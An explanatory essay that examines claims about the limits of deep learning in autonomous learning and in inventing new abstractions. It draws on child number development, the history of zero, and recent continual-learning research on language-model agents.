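# The limits of deep learning in autonomous cognition and in forming new abstractions

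## What does the claim say, and what would test it?

Deep learning is the method behind today's chatbots, image generators and coding assistants. Engineers build a neural network, which does simple arithmetic in many layers, and train it by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce an error or increase a reward. The idea is decades old, but it became the dominant method in artificial intelligence only after 2012, when a network trained on roughly a million labelled photographs recognised objects more accurately than earlier systems.

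Critics make two claims about what deep learning can't do. The first is that its systems can't run their own cognition the way an animal or a small child does, by learning from what happens to them, working out what a new situation requires, and keeping themselves on course. This is a lower limit, because nearly every human can do these things. The second is that they can't create an abstraction (a concept or rule that treats different cases as the same in some respect) unless people have already made it. This is an upper limit, and most people never get past it either. The two claims usually come from different critics with different evidence, and a reader can consistently accept one and reject the other.

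Nobody can test either claim before settling which ability it concerns, what counts as "the system", and how strong the "can't" is. The number zero illustrates all three. People counted for a very long time before anyone treated nothing as a number. Once they did, the same number could describe an empty shelf, a paid-off debt and the result of 5 − 5.

### How engineers build a current system, and how it runs

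A network takes in numbers that stand for pixels or words. Each layer multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple bend to the sums and passes them on. With random weights the output is junk. Training fixes that one small step at a time: show the network an example, measure the error, and work out for every weight whether raising or lowering it would shrink the error. An algorithm called back-propagation does this last piece of bookkeeping. Then each weight moves a little:

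new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

After a huge number of repetitions, the network has what the psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Deep Learning* (2018), called a mapping from inputs to outputs.

In a large language model (LLM), the input is the text so far and the output is a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. If it gave that word a probability of 0.5, the error is about 0.7; if it gave 0.01, the error is about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this error, and nobody programs in grammar or arithmetic. After "7 + 0 =", the error falls if the model gives "7" a higher probability, and it falls by the same amount whether the weights store that particular sum or implement a general rule for adding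 zero. Only testing the model on sums that weren't in its training data can show which it does, and much of the argument about deep learning is about this difference between storing examples and learning general rules.

Prediction is usually only the first stage of training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, software scores them (for example, by checking a final answer or running a program's tests), and training changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This affects the upper limit on what a model can do, because a rewarded attempt doesn't have to resemble anything a person wrote. The procedure works best where scoring is automatic and takes few resources.

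After training, developers normally freeze the weights and put the model into use. Anything specific to a user's situation then has to come from the context, which is the text the model currently has as input, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. Models can adapt a great deal to what's in the context, which researchers call in-context learning. But this doesn't change the weights, so the adaptation is lost when a new conversation starts.

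A frozen network by itself only turns text into more text. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and standing instructions. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model writes the next command. The harness can also save notes to a file and add them to the context later, so the system retains information that isn't stored in the network.

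### The lower limit, as four separate abilities

Suppose an agent of this kind keeps stock for a warehouse whose clerks count but have no zero. When a shelf is empty, they leave its line in the ledger blank.

The agent is learning in context when a clerk tells it to draw a ring for an empty shelf and it does so for the rest of the session. Lasting learning from experience would mean that it still draws rings for empty shelves in a new session a month later, and that the month of work has also made it better at the job in ways nobody wrote down for it.

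Working out goals and rules unaided is a separate ability. Suppose the agent faces an unfamiliar counting game with rings on the board and no instructions. It has to learn by trial and error which moves are legal, how a ring affects a total, and what counts as winning.

Suppose someone now asks the agent to convert forty years of ledgers to the new notation, a task that requires steering long work. Each line is easy to convert. The hard part is noticing, three hundred ledgers in, that a blank line sometimes meant "nobody counted this shelf" rather than "this shelf was empty", then going back to correct the earlier conversions and still finishing the job.

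Finally, suppose the clerks are happy with their blanks and nobody has asked for any of this work. An agent with goals of its own would find the blanks a nuisance and set about fixing them anyway. Only the stricter definitions of autonomous cognition require this, and it's debatable whether they should.

A system can have one of these abilities without the others. A spam filter that updates its weights with every message keeps what it learns but doesn't direct its own work. An agent could work through the ledgers competently for days and keep none of it in its weights. So a result about one ability is weak evidence about the others, and saying that AI "lacks autonomy" conflates them.

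*Bridging the Gap* (Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi, 2025) gives one of the fullest recent statements of the lower limit, listing seven missing capacities. Some fall under the headings above. The paper claims that learning stops when training ends, that goals exist only as prompts, reward functions or task specifications, and that systems "do not act unless instructed". Steering would require others: detecting one's own errors, knowing the limits of one's competence, and reordering goals when circumstances change. The remaining two are a body that gives feedback and the ability to repair outdated internal representations. This is a position paper with no experiments, so its unqualified claims are hypotheses to check. Several of them also describe the frozen network more accurately than an agent with notes and tools.

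### The upper limit, by degrees

"Forming an abstraction" covers achievements of very different difficulty. With zero, they look like this:

1. Applying a learned abstraction. The training text explains zero. The system then gets 5,813 + 0 right, though that sum never appeared in the text.
2. Inferring a familiar abstraction from a few examples. Someone writes that 7 plus a blip is 7 and 12 plus a blip is 12, then asks for 9 times a blip. The system has to spot that "blip" behaves like zero and answer "a blip".
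3. Reaching an abstraction absent from training. Engineers strip every trace of zero from the training data, including the digit, the word and any notation that relies on it. Does the trained system arrive at a number for nothing anyway?
4. Introducing an abstraction that experts adopt. The concept is new to everybody, and mathematicians start using it in their own work because it helps.

Even applying an existing concept can be hard if the new case is very different from the old ones. Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, defined conceptual abstraction as extending a concept to novel situations. People easily extend her example, "bridge", from the Golden Gate to the bridge of a nose, the bridge of a song and a bridge loan, and they can say what is on either side of a bridge across the gender gap. In her account, they do this by analogy,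 mapping the essence of one situation onto another. The equivalent for zero would be understanding "zero hour" or "zero tolerance" in addition to doing arithmetic.

A high score on a puzzle test doesn't settle whether the solver formed any abstraction. Mitchell reviewed a program by Lovett and colleagues that solved 56 of the 60 problems in a standard set of Raven's matrices, the visual pattern puzzles from intelligence tests. It used hand-built symbolic rules and no deep learning. People had already cut the pictures into objects, and the programmers had supplied the vocabulary of shapes, relations and possible changes, so the abstractions came mostly from humans. The same question applies to a trained network, where the humans' contribution is somewhere in a huge amount of training text.

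A test of whether a system can arrive at zero without having encountered it also needs a criterion for success. A symbol counts as the number zero when the system can use it in sums, so that 5 − 5 has an answer and adding that answer to 12 gives 12. Accepting any mark for an empty space would make the test far too easy, because a clerk who draws a ring to keep columns straight has only a placeholder.

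It's also possible to make the test impossible. Critics often say that AI merely recombines existing ideas. But one could call zero a recombination of "number" and "nothing", and on that standard no human ever invented a concept either. For the claim to have content, "new" has to mean something that a human inventor could satisfy. A reasonable version is that the concept was neither in the training data nor in use among people, and that it lets them handle in one stroke what they previously handled case by case. (The zero-free training run wouldn't meet the first condition in full, since people already have zero. It tests whether the ability exists, and it has the advantage that everyone knows the right answer.)

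Adoption by experts is the hardest evidence to dismiss, but it partly reflects fashion, and it is slow. If a system had produced a good new concept last month, experts would not have adopted it yet.

### How strong is "can't", and can't what?

The strongest version of the claim is that no deep network, whatever its design or training, could achieve autonomous cognition or form new abstractions. A more moderate version is that the limit comes from the present recipe of training a network to predict text, applying reinforcement learning, and then freezing its weights. The weakest version is only that deep networks haven't done these things yet.

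Marcus himself pointed out a problem for the strongest version of the claim. Given unlimited data, a deep network can in principle represent any finite, deterministic mapping from inputs to outputs, so some setting of the weights does arithmetic with zero correctly on any finite range of numbers. An impossibility argument has to show that no training process would find such a setting without being given the concept of zero. This is a claim about learning, which is harder to prove than a claim about what networks can represent.

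If an ordinary language model, trained in the ordinary way on zero-free text, came up with zero, and the experimenters could show that it had been given no hints, that would refute all three versions of the claim. Success by a deep network trained with some new method, perhaps one whose weights keep changing in use, would refute "impossible for any deep network" and "not yet done", but not the moderate version, "impossible for present methods". A failure would refute none of them. However, failures would make the moderate version more credible if they persisted as models grew, on tasks that the developers hadn't trained for. Steady improvement on those tasks would count against it, even before any single decisive success.

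The weakest version of the claim is the easiest to defend, and it forecasts nothing. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, a 2026 essay, roughly takes this position, arguing that current systems are strong at searching and recombining ideas but have not yet built a substantial new conceptual framework. One good counterexample would overturn that claim, but it would not contradict any prediction about future systems.

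The claim also depends on what "the system" includes. If it means a bare network with frozen weights, then "it doesn't learn lastingly from experience" is true by construction and needs no experiment. The interesting questions are whether a network with a notes file can do everything that lasting learning is good for, and what happens when engineers let the weights change. A notes file can hold a convention such as a ring for an empty shelf, but it probably can't hold a feel for which clerks miscount, or not easily.

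A checker complicates the upper limit in a similar way. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. In September 2026 OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which it presents as a solution to a famous problem about fluid motion, along with a Lean version. It credited the proof to "an internal OpenAI system". With a checker attached, even a program that printed every possible string of symbols in order would eventually find every proof that the language allows. The search would take too long to be feasible, and no one would credit the program with insight. How much credit a network deserves depends on how few attempts it needed and on who picked the problem. A success by the whole system, including the checker, is a counterexample to a claim about "AI", but not automatically to a claim about the network alone. Critics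 should say in advance which claim they are making, but most of them don't.

### The claim from 2018 to 2025

Three dated statements show how the claim has moved. Later sections test them against newer evidence.

Marcus published his critique in January 2018, nearly five years before ChatGPT, when deep learning was best known for image recognition and Atari games. He listed ten concerns, including its need for large amounts of data, poor transfer to altered tasks and weakness at open-ended inference. He attributed these three, and the ease with which networks can be fooled, to networks being good at interpolating between examples like those they were trained on but bad at extrapolating beyond them. Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far", which people tend to forget when they cite the paper as a proof of impossibility.

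His clearest example, from 1997, uses the rule for adding zero, where the output is the same number as the input. He trained small networks on this rule using only even numbers written in binary, then tested them on odd ones. They handled even numbers they hadn't seen but failed on all the odd ones. Given 15, a network would answer 14. In binary, 15 is 1111, and every even number ends in 0, so training had only pushed the last output towards 0. The network copied the first three digits and wrote 0 for the last, which gives 1110, or 14. Adding more units and layers made no difference.

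The experiment shows less than it seems to. The even numbers, written in binary, fit both "copy every digit" and "copy all but the last digit, then write 0". People prefer the first rule, but nothing in the data favoured it. The networks lacked that preference, and it is an open question whether larger networks with richer training acquire it.

This challenge is hard to pose to newer systems. A current language model can repeat odd numbers, but its training data are full of them, so its success doesn't show that it has met the challenge. Another of Marcus's complaints is partly out of date. He said that deep learning had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, and gave the example of "schmister", a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A present-day model given that definition in its context can tell you who has a schmister. It won't remember the word in the next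 conversation, so the complaint still applies to lasting learning.

Marcus wrote that nothing was wrong with the mathematics underlying deep learning, but that the method needed other tools beside it. He never proposed abandoning it, so his position is nearest to the moderate version. François Chollet, then at Google, had made similar points in a 2017 textbook, and his argument needs a fuller discussion. More recently, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, Marcus argued that language models don't build stable internal models of a situation and keep them up to date, even for chess, where the rules have long been fixed.

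Mitchell wrote in 2021 that "no current AI system" came anywhere close to forming humanlike abstractions or analogies. This is the "not yet" version of the claim, about the most that AI systems could do at the time, and she went on to propose better tests. Her statement predates ChatGPT, so anyone who applies it to today's systems is making a new claim that needs new evidence.

The boldest of the three came from Thane Ruthenis (2025) in *A Bear Case*, a March 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. Ruthenis, who works on agent foundations, the theory of what makes something an agent, asserted both limits. On the lower limit, he wrote that language models have "no seed of true autonomy/agency/generality". On the upper, he predicted that reports of AI systems innovating by themselves would keep appearing and would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. In one such report, he said, the scientists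 had chosen a problem they already knew was ready to be solved and then picked the right hypothesis from several the model offered, which he reckoned was most of the work.

Both predictions rest on Ruthenis's view of what the models have learned. He thinks they can solve only problems whose solutions are in the training data, and problems very similar to those. He says they look more general than this because people have a poor idea of what the training data contain. He may be right about that, but any success could then be explained by supposing that the solution was somewhere in the data. The view can be tested only if somebody controls the training data or names the tasks beforehand.

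His argument that the seed of autonomy is missing is weaker. He says that if it were there, the crude harnesses of early 2023, which ran a model in a loop, would have brought it out. But an ability may not appear without support. A person with no lasting memory and no notebook would also make a poor clerk. One reader replied similarly that language models supply the largest part of human intelligence but lack the brain's systems for memory and staying on task.

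Ruthenis made a more definite prediction in the comments on *A Bear Case*. He expected further training to produce agents with a fixed horizon. Each generation would manage somewhat longer tasks and need steeply more computing power, but none would acquire the compact general skill of keeping on track for as long as a job takes. His opponent thought that this skill had been improving for years and would keep improving as developers trained on more varied tasks. The two forecasts differ in measurable ways.

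Ruthenis said he wasn't fully committed to his model, and he named one development, mathematics being "solved", that might invalidate the rest of his predictions, though he didn't expect it. So another commenter wasn't quite fair in complaining that the evidence Ruthenis would accept against his view already amounted to general intelligence, and that he would therefore concede only once there was nothing left to dispute.

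## What do people do that machines are compared with?

Both claims compare machines with people. The lower limit is based on what nearly every toddler does, and the upper limit on what a few mathematicians have done. Psychologists have studied the toddlers' abilities closely, and historians have documented some of the mathematicians' work. People turn out to be remarkable in some of the ways that critics of deep learning suppose, but surprisingly slow in others.

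### How children direct their own learning

A toddler with an unfamiliar toy might bang it about to see what happens, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions, or imagine what the toy could do. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) use this example in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* to contrast the toddler, who switches between ways of learning by herself, with AI systems, for which engineers choose the data, the order of the training stages and when learning stops.

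Infants learn some things by watching and listening. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost this ability with monkeys. Children learn to walk by doing, starting with rolling, crawling and wobbling rather than imitating how adults walk. Dupoux and colleagues argue that a learner also needs something that controls when it watches and when it acts, and that developers currently do this for AI systems.

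Three experiments show children making such decisions, although the experimenters were studying number. *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2004) describes two of them. In the first, Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke showed infants of about seven months a series of arrays, all with eight dots or all with sixteen, until the infants got bored. Then they showed new arrays of both eight and sixteen dots. They had controlled for the size and density of the arrays, so the infants could detect the change only by number. The infants became interested again when the number changed. They could tell 8 from 16 and 16 from 32, but not 8 from 12.

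The second experiment, from Carey's own laboratory, concerns when to act. Infants of 10 to 14 months watched objects go into a box they could reach into but not see into. If three went in, the infants kept reaching until they had all three, but if four went in, they stopped after retrieving two, or even one. Whether they kept searching depended on their memory of what was in the box, and that memory held about three objects.

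Le, Schneider and Barner (2025), in *The Development of Cardinal Extension*, let 82 older children, aged two to five, choose what to examine. They showed the children five bunnies in blue hats and seven lions in red hats. Then they hid the animals, left the hats in view and asked, for example, how many bunnies there were. Nobody told the children to count the blue hats. Many, but not all, of the children who could already count out large sets worked it out, while those who couldn't yet do this generally failed.

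A programmer could easily write a program that responds less to repeated pictures, so the dots alone are an easy test. The hats are a harder test because the child has to realise that one set can stand in for another and then go and get the information.

### How children get from "one" to every number

Carey argues that learning to count requires a new concept, not just memorised words, because neither of the number systems that infants start with can represent "exactly fifteen". The rough sense of quantity that distinguishes 8 dots from 16 can't separate fifteen from fourteen. The memory that tracks objects in a box holds at most three, and it has a symbol for each object but none for how many there are. Through a process Carey calls bootstrapping, the child gains a concept that she couldn't have expressed in the terms she began with, a kind of learning that the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought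 impossible.

Her main evidence comes from a task called "give me N", in which an experimenter puts out a pile of pennies or toy fish and asks for some number of them. Young two-year-olds can recite "one, two, three, four, five" while touching objects in turn. They hand over one penny when asked for one, but when asked for two, three or five they grab a bunch, which is no bigger for "five" than for "two". Six to nine months later they get "two" right, then some months after that "three", and sometimes "four". At around three and a half, they start using counting to produce any number they're asked for, up to the highest number they can recite.

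Children's mistakes are as informative as their successes. Suppose a child is asked for four fish and puts out six, and the experimenter suggests counting to check. A child who understands counting takes some away, while one who doesn't counts to six and then usually adds more.

Carey explains the sequence as follows. The number words begin as placeholders, a list with an order but no meaning, like "eeny, meeny, miney, mo". The child attaches the first few words to small sets, with help from her object memory and from the grammar of words like "a" and "some". Then she notices a parallel between two kinds of order: moving one word along the list goes with adding one object to the set. From this she infers a general rule:

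if a number word refers to sets of n things, the next word refers to sets of n + 1 things

Evidence from other languages supports the idea that grammar helps children learn the meanings of number words. Chinese and Japanese don't mark singular and plural, and children who speak them learn the list of number words as early as English-speaking children but grasp "one" several months later. Some dialects of Slovenian have a special form for exactly two things. *Ontogenetic Origins of Human Integer Representations* (Carey and Barner, 2019) reports that children who speak these dialects learn "one" and "two" sooner than children whose dialect lacks the form.

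If this is right, a learner that uses symbols before understanding them may still come to understand them, since children begin that way. A language model also begins with symbols and the relations between them. But the child later connects her list to things like pennies and fish, so the theory doesn't show that a system trained only on text could finish the process.

*Giving the boot to the bootstrap* (Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield, 2006) makes the best-known logical objection. It imagines twins, Fran and Jan, who can both recite the words up to "nine" and have both inferred Carey's rule. Fran goes on to learn ordinary counting, but a parent teaches Jan a list that starts again after nine, so that she calls ten cookies "none" and eleven cookies "one". Jan obeys the rule, since each added cookie moves her one word along the list, yet her system has only ten numbers. Marcus's networks were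 in a similar position, because the even numbers they trained on fitted two rules equally well.

Rips and colleagues say that this is worse than the usual trouble with generalising from examples. A child who can recite only as far as nine has no "next word" after nine, so she can't use the rule to continue. She first has to get the structure of the endless list from somewhere else, but that structure is what the rule was meant to explain. This seems right about the rule alone, but real children also learn from adults a list with a pattern in it (twenty-one, twenty-two, thirty-one, thirty-two). Carey and Barner suggest that learning this pattern may eventually convince children that the numbers never end.

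Other objections concern the leap itself, because some of the understanding comes long after the supposed leap and some comes before it. Davidson, Eng and Barner (2012), in *Does learning to count involve a semantic induction?*, tested 84 children who had passed "give me N" and found that they often didn't know which of two numbers on their own list was larger. In a second experiment by Le and colleagues, children who could count often gave two sets the same number word when the sets differed by one item. Wege, Gilmore and Inglis (2025), in *Children's Early Understanding of the Successor Function*, had three- and four-year-olds build sets out of sight, seeing only one object at a time, so that the children had to keep adding one instead of recognising what three things look like. Most children, including some who hadn't yet mastered counting, could do this up to the largest number they could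 produce in plain view.

By 2019, Carey had moved away from the idea that children come to understand counting in a single leap. She and Barner accepted in a paper that year that children may start by counting without understanding what they are doing, and estimated that they fully grasp that "every number has a next one" at about five and a half. The concept is still powerful, but children need three years of practice and a lot of adult help to reach it.

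Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. Spelke (2017), in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number*, objects to using mastery of verbal counting as the test for having the concept of number. Children learn number words, so this test rules out by definition the rival theory that the concept is innate. Tests of machines can go wrong in the same way if the critic defines a concept by how people acquire it.

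### Zero, from a gap to a number

Children learn a list of number words that their ancestors had to build, and Carey and Barner describe how. Many languages had words for only the first three or four numbers. To go further, people kept tallies by matching goods to pebbles, fingers and toes, and eventually the names of body parts could serve as number words. In some dialects of Hup, an Amazonian language, the word for five translates as "one-hand" and ten as "hands-be-finish".

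Zero came much later. Babylonian scribes wrote numbers in base 60, and a sign's value depended on its position. The number 61 is one sixty and one unit, written as a 1 followed by a 1. The number 3,601 is one 3,600, no sixties and one unit, so it looks the same as 61 unless something marks the empty column. The Babylonians eventually adopted a sign for the gap, but only as a placeholder, like the warehouse clerk's ring. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026), which tested whether a language model could discover zero, traces the story back to about 1800 BC and points out that the Babylonians didn't understand zero as a number.

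In 628 the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta gave rules for calculating with zero. A number minus itself is zero, adding zero changes nothing, and multiplying by zero gives zero. Now 5 − 5 had an answer that could be used in further calculations. Brahmagupta also ruled that zero divided by zero is zero, which later mathematicians rejected.

By this dating, about 2,400 years passed between the first positional system and Brahmagupta's rules for zero as a number. That span doesn't measure how hard the step was, because people spent little of it looking for zero and nobody recorded the failed attempts. But no single person went from a world without zero to Brahmagupta's rules. He inherited positional notation and a community of people who calculated. A test that gives one machine an afternoon to invent zero from scratch therefore requires something that no human is known to have done.

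### Whether mental limits help

Aenugu (2026) argues in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition* that humans' poor memory and tendency to get bored push mathematicians towards new abstractions. In her simplest example, someone searching for one item among 1,024 might have to check them all. If the person can consider only four things at a time, they have a reason to sort the items into groups, and groups of groups, with four at each level. Five levels are enough, because 4⁵ = 1,024, so the person considers at most 20 things. In general, the number of steps falls from N to about C × log_C N, where N is the number of items and C is how many things the person can hold in mind. This reduction depends on finding groups whose labels show where to look, which is the hard part.

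Boredom and frustration come in as signals. On Aenugu's account, a person who is working hard and getting nowhere has evidence that the present concepts are too expensive. It's worth looking for a new one when

cost of finding it + cost of solving the problem with it < expected cost of carrying on without it

John Napier, who published logarithms in 1614, complained of the tedium of long multiplications and divisions, which logarithms turn into additions and subtractions. Aenugu also includes zero among her cases, since number systems without a placeholder need clumsy methods of calculation.

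Napier reportedly spent some twenty years on his logarithm tables, and it's doubtful that they ever saved him that much work, but they did save work for astronomers all over Europe. Weighing the work put in against the work saved makes more sense for a community than for an individual, and Aenugu allows for this by counting the savings on future problems.

She concedes that nobody has shown that boredom causes people to form new concepts, and she leaves open how they come up with them. Her cases are also all successes, but many bored people have invented nothing, and other animals have limited memories and no algebra. Her account gives a plausible reason why people look for abstractions. It gives weaker support to her suggestion that machines may need something like boredom to find them, because computing time costs money and a developer could penalise long solutions directly.

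### How much experience each has had

A child who hears 20,000 words a day, a generous estimate for most families, will have heard about 37 million by her fifth birthday. Zeng and colleagues trained a language model that is tiny by current standards on about 48 billion tokens, possibly with repeats (98,000 steps of 480 passages, each 1,024 tokens long). A token is a word or part of one, roughly three-quarters of a word on average, so this is around a thousand times the child's total. Meta reported using more than 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3, released in 2024, which is roughly 300,000 times what the child has heard. Many developers of leading models no longer publish how many tokens they use for training.

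People clearly learn a language from far less language than these models use, but it is harder to say whether they learn from less information overall. Children also see and handle things, and they often hear "two cookies" while looking at two cookies. Models, meanwhile, learn a good deal of law and chemistry that no five-year-old knows. Children are slow at some things too, and many take half a year or more to go from understanding "one" to understanding "two", even though they hear "two" constantly.

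### What a fair comparison has to settle

The right comparison for the lower limit is an ordinary person. For the upper limit, critics tend to pick Brahmagupta or someone like him, and almost everyone alive would fail that comparison. Critics could reply that genius is an ordinary ability on a larger scale. *Starting small* (Schneider et al., 2021) discusses the idea that children build everyday concepts by analogy, much as Kepler built his theories. If that's true, a fair test of a machine could use a small new concept that most people would come up with. If it isn't, the upper limit separates a few people from both machines and everyone else.

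A single model should also be compared with a single person, and individuals achieve much less without their culture. Carey cites Peter Gordon's work with the Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has words for roughly "one", "two" and "many" but no count list. They have the same two basic number systems as everyone else, but Gordon found no representation of large exact numbers. The right comparison for the whole of human mathematics would be a large population of AI systems that could store results, criticise them and pass them on for a long time.

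Evolution complicates comparisons of how much experience people and machines learn from. Infants arrive with a rough sense of quantity and an ability to track objects, whereas a network starts from random weights. Dupoux and colleagues treat evolution as an outer loop of learning that sets the starting point for learning within each lifetime. On that view, some of a model's training corresponds to human evolution rather than to childhood. But the human genome has only about three billion letters, less than a gigabyte, and does not encode the rules of arithmetic. It seems fair to count evolution as experience when explaining how a child explores a box, but much less so when explaining how people arrived at the concept of zero.

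People and machines also need to have the same time, information and number of attempts, or the experimenter should at least report them. Le and colleagues let a child who gave the wrong number of fish count again and fix it, and they credited her with a number if she got it right on two tries out of three. A test that marks only a model's first answer is stricter, while one that lets a model try ten thousand times against an automatic checker is far more lenient.

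People can also fail to generalise from what they were trained on. Carey and Barner describe an experiment with 60 children who had recently learned to count properly. The experimenters showed them pairs of pictures, such as ten animals next to twenty, and trained them until they could reliably pick out the "ten". They then tested the children on the same numbers, with new animals in new arrangements. The children scored between 40 and 52 per cent, no better than guessing. Carey and Barner conclude that the meaning of "ten" doesn't come from the rough sense of quantity. If a neural network had produced those scores, critics would probably have said it had memorised the pictures.

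## Do today's systems keep learning from their own experience?

In their March 2026 paper, Dupoux and colleagues say that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once developers release them. By contrast, a four-year-old who can't tell ten animals from twenty today will probably learn to within a year or so.

Their main complaint is that engineers manage the learning. Engineers choose the data and the reward, and set the order of the training stages. When the world changes, the engineers repeat this work and release a new model. A bigger training set helps, but everyday life still includes cases that no training set covered, which an animal handles by learning on the spot.

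### Watching, acting, and choosing between them

Dupoux and colleagues divide a learner into three parts. System A learns from observation. Somebody supplies raw data and a rule for turning each item into a question with an answer, such as hiding the next word of a sentence. Training then looks for

weights that minimise the average, over the data, of error(prediction from the question, answer)

In the first stage of training, a language model learns only by observing data. This method works well with huge amounts of data and finds general features in them. But a system that only observes can't choose what data it gets next, and it has trouble distinguishing causes from coincidences.

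System B learns from action. It looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, that will

maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. Because γ is less than 1, later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now is worth 8.1. System B can find solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it usually needs a great many attempts and a precisely defined reward, and few workplaces provide either.

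If System A can predict the result of an action, System B can plan instead of trying everything. System B can also collect the data that System A needs. Engineers have already built combinations like this for games. DeepMind's program MuZero learned its own model of Go and of video games and used it to plan moves.

System M would control the other two. It would monitor signals like prediction errors and uncertainty to decide when to switch between watching, acting and replaying old memories. Parts of it already exist in programs that request the examples they would learn most from, replay their most surprising experiences more often, or adjust the difficulty of their own training. Nobody has joined these parts into one controller, and Dupoux and colleagues call their design a blueprint. They propose to fix System M's basic rules before the learner's "birth" and to find good rules by simulating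 millions of lifetimes. They think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away.

The paper contains no experiment in which a machine with a System M learns something that a machine without one can't. It therefore makes a good case that AI systems are built very differently from animals, but a weaker case that they can't learn after release.

### Why developers keep the weights fixed

A tiny network shows the main difficulty. Suppose it predicts how many crates a warehouse receives each day by adding two weights, one shared by all sites and one for the particular site. Every weight starts at 0. The northern site receives 10 crates a day, and training on it raises both weights equally until each is 5. Then the engineers train the network on the southern site alone, which receives 2. The prediction there starts at 5 + 0, which is 3 too high, so training lowers both weights by 1.5:

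south: 3.5 + (−1.5) = 2

north: 3.5 + 5 = 8.5

The network now gets the south right and the north wrong, although nothing in the north has changed. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) dates its discovery in neural networks to 1989. A large model has the same problem on a vast scale because the same weights contribute to almost everything it can do.

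The problem in this example is easy to fix by alternating between the two sites during training. The model could then have settled on a shared weight of 4, a northern weight of 6 and a southern weight of −2, which are right for both sites. This is why developers shuffle their training data, and one common remedy is to mix old examples in with the new. Choosing those old examples is harder for a model trained on trillions of words, because there are so many to choose from.

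*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) measured forgetting in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. In each of three rounds, the experimenters trained the model on 500 facts that had changed since the previous snapshot, then tested it on facts that hadn't changed. One training method keeps the model close to its own earlier answers, which should protect old knowledge, but the model's score on the unchanged facts still fell from about 0.30 in the first round to about 0.15 in the third, where 1 is perfect. With a reinforcement learning method, the model learned some of the new facts without a comparable loss, so how much a model forgets depends a good deal on how engineers update it.

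Developers have other reasons to leave the weights alone. Training takes much more memory than running a model, since the usual algorithm stores a slope and two running averages for every weight. One model also serves many people, and an update based on one customer's documents could change everyone else's answers or leak the documents. Developers can reduce both problems by training a small set of extra weights for each customer, called an adapter, and leaving the main network unchanged. But a company tests a model's safety with particular weights, and the results may not hold after the weights change. Dupoux and colleagues concede that the more freely a system learns, the harder it is to guarantee that it will keep to its intended aims.

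These are good reasons for developers to be careful. They don't show that a deep network is unable to keep learning.

### What a system can keep outside its weights

The usual reply to Dupoux and colleagues is that the whole system can learn even when the network inside it stays the same. *Continual Learning Exam* describes learning with a formula that covers both:

(new weights, new stored state) = update(old weights, old stored state, experience)

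The stored state is whatever the harness keeps outside the network. When the weights are frozen, only this state changes, but those changes can still improve later work. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) goes further and argues that agents can learn continually through an evolving memory, without continuously updating the weights.

The simplest way for a system to keep learning from its experience is in-context learning, where everything that has happened stays in the context. But the context has a maximum length, takes more computation as it fills, and is lost when the session ends.

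Written notes prevent that loss only for the facts, lessons or procedures that the agent wrote down, and a bad note can do lasting harm. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a game about making gems. After one combination of ingredients failed, the agent wrote itself instructions that ruled out many untried combinations, including one that would have worked.

When the store grows too big for the context, the harness has to search it and retrieve only the entries that look relevant. If the search misses a useful entry, the agent gets no benefit from having stored it. The search can also retrieve an entry that doesn't apply. In an example from *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a rule for repairing one kind of programming error turns up in the instructions for repairing other kinds.

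Test-time training changes a model's weights while the model is in use. The software turns the current input, or similar examples, into a small training exercise and takes a few training steps. Some versions then restore the original weights, so the model doesn't keep what it learned. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested one of these on six years of company reports, using them to predict whether each share price would rise. The model's accuracy never clearly changed from its starting level. Other versions keep the new weights and have to deal with the model forgetting what it learned earlier. Dupoux and colleagues count all these methods as "minor variations" on a rigid system, given that a child learns an entire language after birth.

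Finally, developers can retrain often on records of how people used the last model. This puts experience into the weights, where it lasts. However, engineers still choose the data, and one warehouse's odd way of keeping its ledger is unlikely to make it into the next release.

### How much agents improve with experience

A capable model can do well on a series of tasks without learning anything from them. To separate the two, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, ran each system with its memory of earlier tasks and again without it, and calculated

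gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 25 per cent, because memory added 15 of the 60 points the system was missing.

In one of the six kinds of work tested, an agent had to answer 40 questions about an unfamiliar database, using as few exploratory queries as possible. The tables had unhelpful names, and prices were in cents for some products and dollars for others. An agent that remembered these quirks could use far fewer queries. Halfway through, the experimenters reorganised the database, which made some of what the agent had learned wrong.

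Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context had the best gain across the six, at 25.4 per cent. With a notepad instead, it gained 18.2 per cent. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1 per cent with its full history, but only 8.6 per cent with a system that distilled its experience into a playbook, which was also the most expensive system in the test. Agents often stuck to a mistaken early conclusion after feedback had shown their answers were wrong. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that changes the weights, and companies have released stronger models since the test.

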